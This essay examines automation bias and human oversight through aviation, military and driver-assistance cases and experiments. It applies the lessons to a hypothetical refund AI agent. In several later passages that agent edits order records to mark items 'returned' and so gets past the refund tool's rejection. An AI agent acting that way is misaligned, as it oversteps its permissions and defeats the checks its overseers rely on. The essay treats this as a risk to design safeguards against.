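The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they tend to push the nose up when the plane flies at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If one sensor measured a steep enough angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilot moved the stabilizer back and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

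On October 29, 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic majority published in 2020, describes how Boeing employees met in 2013 to decide what to call the new software. They warned in the minutes that emphasizing it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. The reason given in a Boeing database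 was that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost".

Boeing replied that its employees had told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and customers about MCAS by name for years and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS but objects mainly to how Boeing presented it.

Some engineers apparently believed the description. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. Some people at Boeing therefore honestly believed in the category while others used it to avoid costs, so better information would have helped only the first group.

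### How the category affected certification

The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the House Transportation Committee, found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not review it in detail. The FAA and manufacturers use "issue papers" to settle questions about a design. None of the 88 issue papers produced during the MAX's certification specifically addressed MCAS.

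JATR believes that FAA staff who knew the details would probably have required such a paper. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. This is the best evidence in the case that a category changed oversight, although it rests on experts' judgement about what the FAA would have done.

Limited staff may also explain some of what the FAA missed. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans to Boeing. Its office for overseeing the company had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. With so few staff, the office might have missed the danger even if Boeing had consistently described MCAS as new.

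Boeing's own safety assessment had different problems, which the US National Transportation Safety Board examined in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving and correct it. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognize a problem and three to react, and MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second:

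0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that pilots could easily handle a movement of that size. But a pilot who needs ten seconds to respond lets the stabilizer move about two and a half times as far. In November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result repeatedly in internal documents but, according to the House Transportation Committee, never gave it to the FAA.

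JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's times. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. As automation became more reliable, pilots probably watched it less closely, so the unchanged assumption became less safe.

The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. Boeing made the stabilizer move but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, rather than recognize a single problem as the simulator pilots did.

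Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, so the link to Speed Trim can't fully explain the "major" rating. The link fits better with what happened when the software changed. Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software beyond Revision C, which had only the high-speed values. The certified plane used Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. A company makes much the same decision when it switches the model inside its refund agent without new tests.

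One Boeing employee expected MCAS to stop when it failed, as people expect of a script. In June 2016, an adviser to Boeing's certification staff asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", but it did not shut down on either accident flight.

### What pilots knew

Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move from the NG to the MAX with no more than "Level B" training, which can consist of lectures or computer lessons, without a simulator. In March 2016, a few hours after its managers approved the low-speed redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who granted the request didn't know about the redesign, and the House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request did.

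The FAA board that assesses training was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. Indonesian investigators concluded that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim, even though MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the NG, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a faulty angle sensor to the flight manual, without mentioning MCAS. Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS three days later. When the Ethiopian crew had the same problem the following March, they discussed the switches that cut off electric power to the stabilizer, and the flight data suggest they used them. The plane was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. MCAS activated again about half a minute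 before the crash, after someone had apparently turned the switches back on.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same plane with the same faulty reading and no description of MCAS in their manual. They noticed that the plane kept trimming itself nose-down, used the cutoff switches and landed safely. So pilots could survive the failure without knowing what MCAS was, though even knowing the right procedure did not guarantee survival. Better manuals would probably have helped, but the design made survival depend too much on the crew's speed and luck.

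### What changed before the MAX flew again

In the NTSB's announcement, its chairman said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...". Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to require changes to equipment, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also wanted better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

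The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight-control and display software and revised procedures. The table lists the changes most relevant here. The sensor change comes from Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the limit on activations from Aviation Today (2020), and the training requirement from the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

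| | Original MAX | MAX after November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One high reading could activate MCAS | Both sensors must agree, or Speed Trim, including MCAS, switches off |
| Repetition | MCAS could activate again after the pilot trimmed | MCAS activates at most once per high-angle event, and trimming doesn't reset it |
| Pilot procedures | The crew manual left out MCAS | Airlines must add new and revised procedures to the flight manual |
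| Training | Boeing aimed for no simulator training | Pilots must train on MCAS, including in a simulator |

The software changes protect even pilots who still think of MCAS as a minor feature, because a single bad sensor can no longer make it push the nose down repeatedly. The procedures and simulator sessions depend more on what pilots learn and remember.

MCAS is still part of Speed Trim, so regulators kept that classification and corrected the expectations attached to it. The description was accurate, but it had led people to wrongly infer that the software was familiar, weak and unlikely to need its own review.

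A good safety record since 2020 would not show how much each change helped, because Boeing and the airlines made them together. Fatal crashes are also rare, at about one per 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights worldwide in the five years before JATR's report. To find out whether pilots now understand MCAS, someone would have to question them or watch them handle a surprise failure in a simulator.

### Training against mode confusion

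In many automated systems, the same control does different things in different modes. On July 6, 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 let their Boeing 777 get too slow on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to maintain speed, but earlier actions had put it into a "hold" mode, in which it did not. The plane hit a seawall, and three people died.

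US investigators concluded in 2014 that the crew had mismanaged the approach. They also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. They recommended better training to correct pilots' beliefs about when the autothrottle does and does not act. They also recommended work on low-speed warnings, which could help a pilot whose belief is still wrong.

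There is little evidence on whether such training works in flight. JATR cites a 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams that tested how airline pilots handled abnormal events, though not mode confusion in particular. The pilots took much longer to recognize and respond to problems than FAA guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. They also handled events better in the familiar form used in training than when the same kinds of event came as a surprise. A pilot who has passed a lesson on autothrottle modes may therefore still fail to notice that the autothrottle is in the wrong mode on a real approach.

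An older 737 problem is a rare case where we can see what happened after a correction reached airlines. In 2005, Helios Airways flight 522 failed to pressurize as it climbed, and a horn sounded. On the ground, the same horn warns that the plane isn't ready for takeoff, and the crew apparently mistook it for that warning. All 121 people on board died.

The FAA then required crews to put on their oxygen masks when the horn sounded in flight. Some time later, according to JATR, an FAA inspector was on board a major US airline's 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. Reports of similar failures continued, so in 2008 the FAA also required a briefing before the first flight of the day. It later ordered separate warning lights for the two conditions, so that pilots could see which meaning applied instead of having to remember it.

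One observed crew can't show how often the written procedure failed, but the continuing reports suggest that such failures weren't rare. JATR expects a briefing to work better than a manual entry because a crew is more likely to remember a procedure it has just discussed. JATR gives no figures for the improvement.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles with radar and can shoot them down. Both can leave every identification to a person, identify threats automatically but leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire without human input unless someone stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used these similar systems.

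The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training emphasized drills over judgement, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to favor "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified and shot down two coalition aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The philosophy paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts the Patriot losses among the most tragic results of automation bias. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had accepted its misidentification of the aircraft and approved the attack.

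The crews' trust also came from a different kind of fight. Take an invented example in which the system wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile and recognizes every enemy. If ten friendly aircraft and ten enemies appear in a day, hardly any "hostile" label is wrong:

(10 × 0.001) / (10 × 0.001 + 10) ≈ 0.1%

If 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy appear, half of the labels are wrong:

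(1,000 × 0.001) / (1,000 × 0.001 + 1) = 50%

The equipment is equally accurate on both days. An operator who knows its exact error rate could still trust it far too much after moving from one setting to the other. A person who approves an AI agent's refund decisions has the same problem if the company starts sending the agent a new kind of complaint.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the losses on several human and technical failures, including Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. It called for giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the losses for the Army and discussed them again in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that supervising such a system takes expertise that crews can't get from routine drills.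 Giving a person the final decision does little if that person doesn't know enough to disagree with the system.

The Navy relied more on human judgement. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

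The two cases don't show that either approach is safer. The services faced different threats 15 years apart, and a handful of disasters is too few to establish an error rate. The Navy's manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so the manual may reflect what the Navy learned from it more than how the crew had been trained.

The manual also shows that distrusting a machine can be dangerous. It tells sailors that if an aircraft sends no correct identification signal and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An operator who doubts the equipment can still kill the wrong people. A crew needs a way to tell when the equipment is wrong and enough time to do so.

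Kahn and colleagues recommend that organizations regularly review whether their policies suit what a system can do. They don't report testing whether Patriot crews challenged wrong labels more often after the Army's changes, so we don't know how much the crews' beliefs improved.

### Names for driver assistance

Drivers tend to mistake an assistant for an autonomous system, which is the opposite of the mistake the manager made with the refund agent. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The industry calls this Level 2 automation.

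In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, tested whether a driving system's name affects what drivers think is safe. About 2,000 drivers answered questions about Level 2 systems knowing only their names, not the car brands. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". About 6% thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

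The survey shows that people attach expectations to a system's name, but some respondents had surely heard of Tesla's Autopilot and may have been thinking of the product. Most had probably never used any of the systems. Mueller and colleagues at IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users in 2022 and found a different ranking. Of those with Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads and watches the driver's face, so experience with a system may shape expectations more than its name does.

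California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. It gave Tesla time to fix the problem and avoid a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it did not impose the suspension. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding of false advertising.

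The effect of the new wording will be hard to measure. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering the basic Autopilot package on new cars in the United States and Canada, so buyers lost the name and the product at about the same time. Owners of older cars may also keep using the old name. A useful study would ask new owners what they think their car can do and record where they look while it steers.

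### Training and monitoring drivers

A driver can know the rules and still stop paying attention. In 2016, shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the system. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he admitted to missing exits while absorbed in calls and emails, and added that this was "not a recommended use". Few people could have been better informed about the product. His mistake looks like complacency, and a more modest name than Autopilot would probably not have prevented it.

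Most car owners get little training. They often learn what a system does by using it, and a software update may come with only a written note. Even detailed information doesn't always help. *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer et al., 2019) found that people in a driving simulator who had been told about the system's abilities and limits were no better at deciding when to take control than those who had not. A driver may know that a car struggles with faded lane markings and still not notice them in time.

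Monitoring drivers addresses their behavior directly. The driver in the fatal 2016 crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

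In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to update their software. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training and, as Kahn and colleagues note, could ignore the written summary and some of the new safety features. NHTSA opened an investigation into the recall in April 2024, which shows that the regulator did not consider the problem solved, though it doesn't prove that the update failed.

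Drivers respond to reminders. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people used Autopilot for about 12,000 miles, and warnings that escalated because the driver hadn't responded fell by 64% after the first week. But the system measured attention by whether the driver's hands moved the wheel. Drivers could learn to give the wheel a small tug while thinking about something else, so their better compliance doesn't show that they watched the road more. A clerk who must click "I have checked the receipt" before approving a refund might similarly learn to click without checking.

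### Which changes depended on beliefs

The table separates the changes by what they acted on. Several organizations combined both kinds, so it is often impossible to tell which one worked.

| Change | What it acted on | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS in pilots' procedures and simulator training | Beliefs and skills | No separate measure, because the software changed too |
| Two sensors and one activation per event | Equipment | The new design blocks the repeated activations seen in the crashes |
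| Oxygen-mask procedure for the 737's horn | Beliefs | Crews continued to misread the horn |
| More operator control of Patriot | Rules, equipment and skills | No before-and-after test of crews' decisions |
| End of the name "Autopilot" in California marketing | Beliefs | Too entangled with changes to the product |
| Reminders and suspensions for Tesla drivers | Behavior | Fewer escalated warnings, with no clear evidence of better attention |

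The evidence is strongest for the changes to equipment, partly because they are easier to test. An engineer can feed the flight computer one false reading and see whether MCAS activates, but nobody can check as directly whether thousands of pilots will recognize a failure when several alarms go off at once. The stronger evidence for equipment changes therefore doesn't show that correcting beliefs is useless.

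Equipment can also create new problems. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed measurements on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the plane, did not recover, and crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues describe the concern that Airbus's protective automation had made pilots too dependent on it, the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about.

A change to equipment also depends on what its designers believe. The Boeing employee who thought that MCAS would shut down with a faulty sensor had no reason to ask for a second sensor. At the appliance company, removing the agent's ability to edit order records would protect every clerk who thinks of it as a script. But someone must first realize that the agent might edit a record to get past a refusal, especially the person who sets up its account.

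## Training and design measures that change reliance on automation

The changes to the 737 MAX came all at once, but laboratory experiments can test one measure at a time. However, many of these experiments end within a day or two, and the appliance company needs its clerks to stay alert for years.

### Meeting a failure in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its work by clicking on readings. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults.

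The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice.

Three faults later the aid missed another one, and the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The warned group had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice. Training of this kind may therefore do little more than prepare people for the first failure, which matters much more when that failure could delete a database than when it would do little damage.

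What the students learned from missed faults also didn't carry over to the aid's diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, split almost evenly between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. A manager who has seen the refund agent pay a wrong amount might start checking amounts but still never compare returns with the warehouse.

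With so few students, all of these percentages are rough. The test also took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so it can't show whether the effect would last a month.

### Explaining the errors

Telling people about errors takes less effort than staging them. Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews also compared three sets of instructions. On average, crews told that they *could* verify the aid's directives followed 3.84 of its six wrong ones, and crews told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31. A third group, who also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

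The explanation cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Neither the word "must" nor an on-screen "Verify" prompt beside every directive had a detectable effect. Nothing Skitka tried reduced errors of omission, such as the kettle refund. This may be because a directive gives people a chance to remember the lesson, whereas a missing alarm gives them nothing to react to.

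Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because even the best-instructed crews followed more than two of the six wrong directives. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had been trained on AI were still influenced by faulty advice.

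A lesson could also describe the particular mistakes a system makes. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why lessons about a language model's errors have done little to reduce overreliance. Such a lesson can work only if many of the errors fall into recognizable groups and someone describes those groups accurately. The researchers found such groups for the models and tasks they studied. They also note that the accuracy of people's final answers is a poor test of the lesson, because a person may rightly decide not to use the model and then get the answer wrong unaided. For example, a clerk who correctly rejects the agent's 55-euro proposal may still not know what to pay.

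### Whether knowing more about AI helps

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than people who know nothing about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to it. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top.

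The AI's recommendations were right or wrong at random, so a person who often changed their answer accepted good advice as well as bad. The middle group therefore isn't necessarily the most gullible. The experiment also compared different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show that a short course on AI would move a manager from 20% to 25%, or that a longer one would bring the figure down.

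When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest military training as an explanation for the gap but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this skill and for knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI had no detectable effect of its own in that analysis, but the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship and would have missed a curved one.

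### Teaching a missing category

None of these measures is meant to change what kind of thing people think the system is. Chi's theory predicts that people can't reclassify something until they have the right category, so a teacher should supply the category first. Slotta and Chi tested this with electric current, which students tend to think of as a substance flowing through a wire. One group used a computer module about processes in which many small interactions produce a pattern, while a control group did a computer task that taught nothing about categories. Both groups then read the same physics text on electricity.

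The students who had used the module gave better explanations of electric current and better answers to problems about it. In SERC (2010), a collection of teaching resources, Slotta recalls that their "way of talking about those problems changed" too. The experiments date from 1993 to 1995, but the full article appeared in 2006.

Slotta and Chi's training is the closest model for correcting a manager who thinks of an agent as a script. A lesson might begin with simple systems that look for another route when one is blocked, then ask what a refund agent will do when the refund tool rejects its request. But Slotta and Chi measured how well students understood physics, which doesn't show whether similar training would change how managers act. A manager could answer the question correctly and still reuse an old service account for the agent.

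Managers' years of experience with scripts may also get in the way of this training. *Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training* describes the same kind of lesson for engineering students near the end of their degrees. The lesson was apparently less successful with heat transfer. One explanation the researchers consider is that the students had already taken courses on the subject. Another is that the test questions didn't measure understanding well.

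### Making people answer for accuracy

A company can also change the consequences for people who miss an error, without trying to change their beliefs. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did do better, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) links that feeling with more checking of the automation. Pilots may already feel responsible for their flights, so an experimenter can add little. Or perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more, in which case the feeling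 itself may have no effect. Either way, a company can't assume that naming someone as accountable on a form will make that person feel accountable.

Incentives also depend on how long a check takes. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice once checking became more worthwhile. In the simplified version of the model by Huang and colleagues, a clerk lost 0.65 minutes by making a one-minute check on an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong. The company could make the clerk's check pay by raising the personal cost of an uncaught error from 60 minutes of trouble to more than 150. It could also make the check faster:

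0.01 × 0.80 × (60 × 0.90 − 10) = 0.35 minutes, or about 21 seconds

If the screen showed the warehouse scan beside the order and the clerk could compare them in 15 seconds, checking would be worth the effort without any threat. This is probably better than threatening the clerk, since a clerk who fears the consequences of an error may also hide it.

### Slowing the decision down

Some designs force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs online with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it misidentified the ingredient to replace.

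In the ordinary design, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three alternatives made people decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three slower designs | 48% | 27% |
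| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, the slower designs helped, but people did far better with no AI at all. Across all the meals, people did better with either kind of AI design than alone, and the two kinds worked about equally well. A company would therefore gain most from the slower designs when accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than missing a good one.

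Users may resist these measures. People gave higher trust and preference ratings to the designs with which they did worse when the AI was wrong. *Is That Clear?* describes the same tension in other research, where prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance but got worse reviews. A 30-second wait for each of 400 refund actions would also add three hours and 20 minutes to a clerk's day. The study took only about 15 minutes per person, so it can't show whether people would learn to look at their phones while they waited.

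Research with language models suggests some lighter measures. According to *Is That Clear?*, people rely less on a model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, and questions that prompt people to reason about an answer help them spot flawed claims. Links to sources can help people reject wrong answers. Explanations are riskier because they can make people accept both right and wrong answers more readily.

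Feedback doesn't always help either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned immediately how well they had done with an automated aid whose reliability changed over time, but their trust didn't follow those changes. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, people who learned the right answers came to distrust a bad advisor. That advisor was always wrong in the early conversations, and a gradual change in reliability may be much harder to notice.

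### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this kind of research to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that argues for its recommendations but does not report a trial. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs.

They also describe the risk of a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Tired reviewers would approve plans that are easy to skim, developers would treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training would then favor agents that produce such plans.

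The proposed remedies cover working practices as well as the interface. Developers could have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, or group related actions so that a person can judge them together. In the kettle case, grouping would put the status change beside the refund request that the tool had just rejected, which would make the change look much more suspicious. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding speed and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

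Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring the reviewers too. If reviewers approve cases at the same rate as before but spend less time on each, or no longer ask for more information when a case has higher stakes, their attention may be slipping. The researchers acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed could also simply leave each case open for longer.

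The authors write that breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors stay effective even as a reviewer's judgment declines, because these measures don't depend on that judgment. This claim needs qualification. A planted error can reveal a tired reviewer's poor judgment, but whether a break or retraining then restores it is a separate question. The authors also call for research to evaluate such measures on agents.

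### What each measure could do at the refund desk

The appliance company could measure how many errors its clerks catch by planting false returns, with a safeguard so that no money moves. Researchers already use this method. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that put plausible misinformation into a model's answers and checked whether it ended up in people's finished work. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command was similar.

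A company needs to plant many errors to estimate precisely how often clerks catch them. If clerks catch 8 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. Telling clerks which errors they missed would also train them. Because the Berlin students learned so narrowly, the company should plant several kinds of error, including wrong amounts, false returns and vouchers that nobody authorized.

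Mitchell and colleagues would also plant tests for the agent, such as a task it can't complete. The company could create a dummy order for which the refund tool rejects every request, then run the agent on it many times while the manager watches. A manager who sees the agent change the status to "returned" would learn about the problem before launch, without needing a lesson on how agents differ from simple automation.

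Compulsory second review sounds safe but depends on the reviewers being independent. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and one's misses had nothing to do with the other's, together they would catch

1 − 0.864 × 0.864 = 0.25

or about 25%. They would catch fewer if each assumed that the other was checking, and Skitka's crews suggest that a second person can add nothing detectable. Her crews worked side by side, however. A second reviewer who never sees the first one's decision, and who has the warehouse records open, might do much better.

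Naming a human owner for each agent could keep everyone from assuming that checking its work is someone else's job. The owner would need the authority to restrict the agent's access and enough time to read its cases. An owner without these would mostly be someone to blame when things go wrong. Giving each agent its own identity mainly helps the company trace actions to the agent that took them, but it also lets the company restrict one agent's access without breaking other programs. A plain name such as "refund-agent-2" seems wiser than "Kevin", given how some managers responded to ALEX-3.

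The table shows which oversight decision each measure could change and the nearest evidence for it.

| Measure at the refund desk | Decision it could change | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff see the agent make false returns in a sandbox | Permissions and monitoring | Students with a fault-diagnosis aid, tested the same day |
| Teach managers how goal-seeking systems behave | All three | Physics lessons, with no oversight decisions |
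| Have clerks choose an amount before seeing the agent's | Approval of single refunds | Online choices about meals |
| Plant errors among reviewed cases | Monitoring | A test of attention with a coding agent, which didn't try to improve it |
| Name a human owner | All three | Mixed results on accountability with a cockpit aid |
| Give each agent its own identity | Permissions and attribution | Surveys of how many companies do it, which don't measure results |
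| Require a second reviewer | Monitoring | No detectable effect in simulated flight |

### Correcting beliefs or setting safe defaults

Most of these measures work only if a person notices something or remembers a lesson. A company can instead set defaults that protect it regardless of what managers believe. The refund agent could start with an account that lets it read orders and refund no more than the customer paid. Anyone who wanted it to edit records would have to request that access.

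Suppose 100 managers at a company each set up an agent, and 60 of them would reuse an old account with broad access. Training that persuades half of those 60 leaves 30 agents with broad access. If the company instead issues narrow accounts automatically and only 10 managers ask for more, 10 agents have broad access. The default also keeps working after managers forget the training and when new managers arrive. It works even if managers reuse old accounts because they are in a hurry, rather than because they mistake agents for simple automation, since it makes the narrow account the convenient choice.

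Defaults have a weakness that courses don't. If the person who designs the narrow account forgets to exclude the order-status field, every agent in the company can change it. With a 10% chance of that mistake, the expected number of exposed agents is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

This is still fewer than 30, but the default would lose its advantage if the chance of the mistake rose above about 22%. A bad default is also hard to notice, since managers have little reason to inspect an account that the company has called safe. The designer's mental model therefore matters more than any single manager's, so the company might do best to train the designer first and test the account with the dummy order.

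People also get around defaults that slow them down, as many Claude Code users did with its permission prompts. If half of the 100 managers asked for broader access and got it, the narrow account would do worse than the course. Whoever approves those requests has to judge whether the agent needs the access and what it might do with it, and that judgment again depends on their beliefs. Even accurate beliefs won't settle every request, since Colaiacovo and Koning's results suggest that willingness to delegate also matters.

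Defaults work best for permissions, because the order system can enforce them. They help less with monitoring. For example, they can send a clerk every return that has no matching warehouse scan, but the clerk still has to read it. They help least with attribution. A company can keep full logs by default and ask managers to write down what they expect before launch, but someone still has to interpret the records. An investigator who thinks of the agent as a script may read a complete log and still look for a bug.
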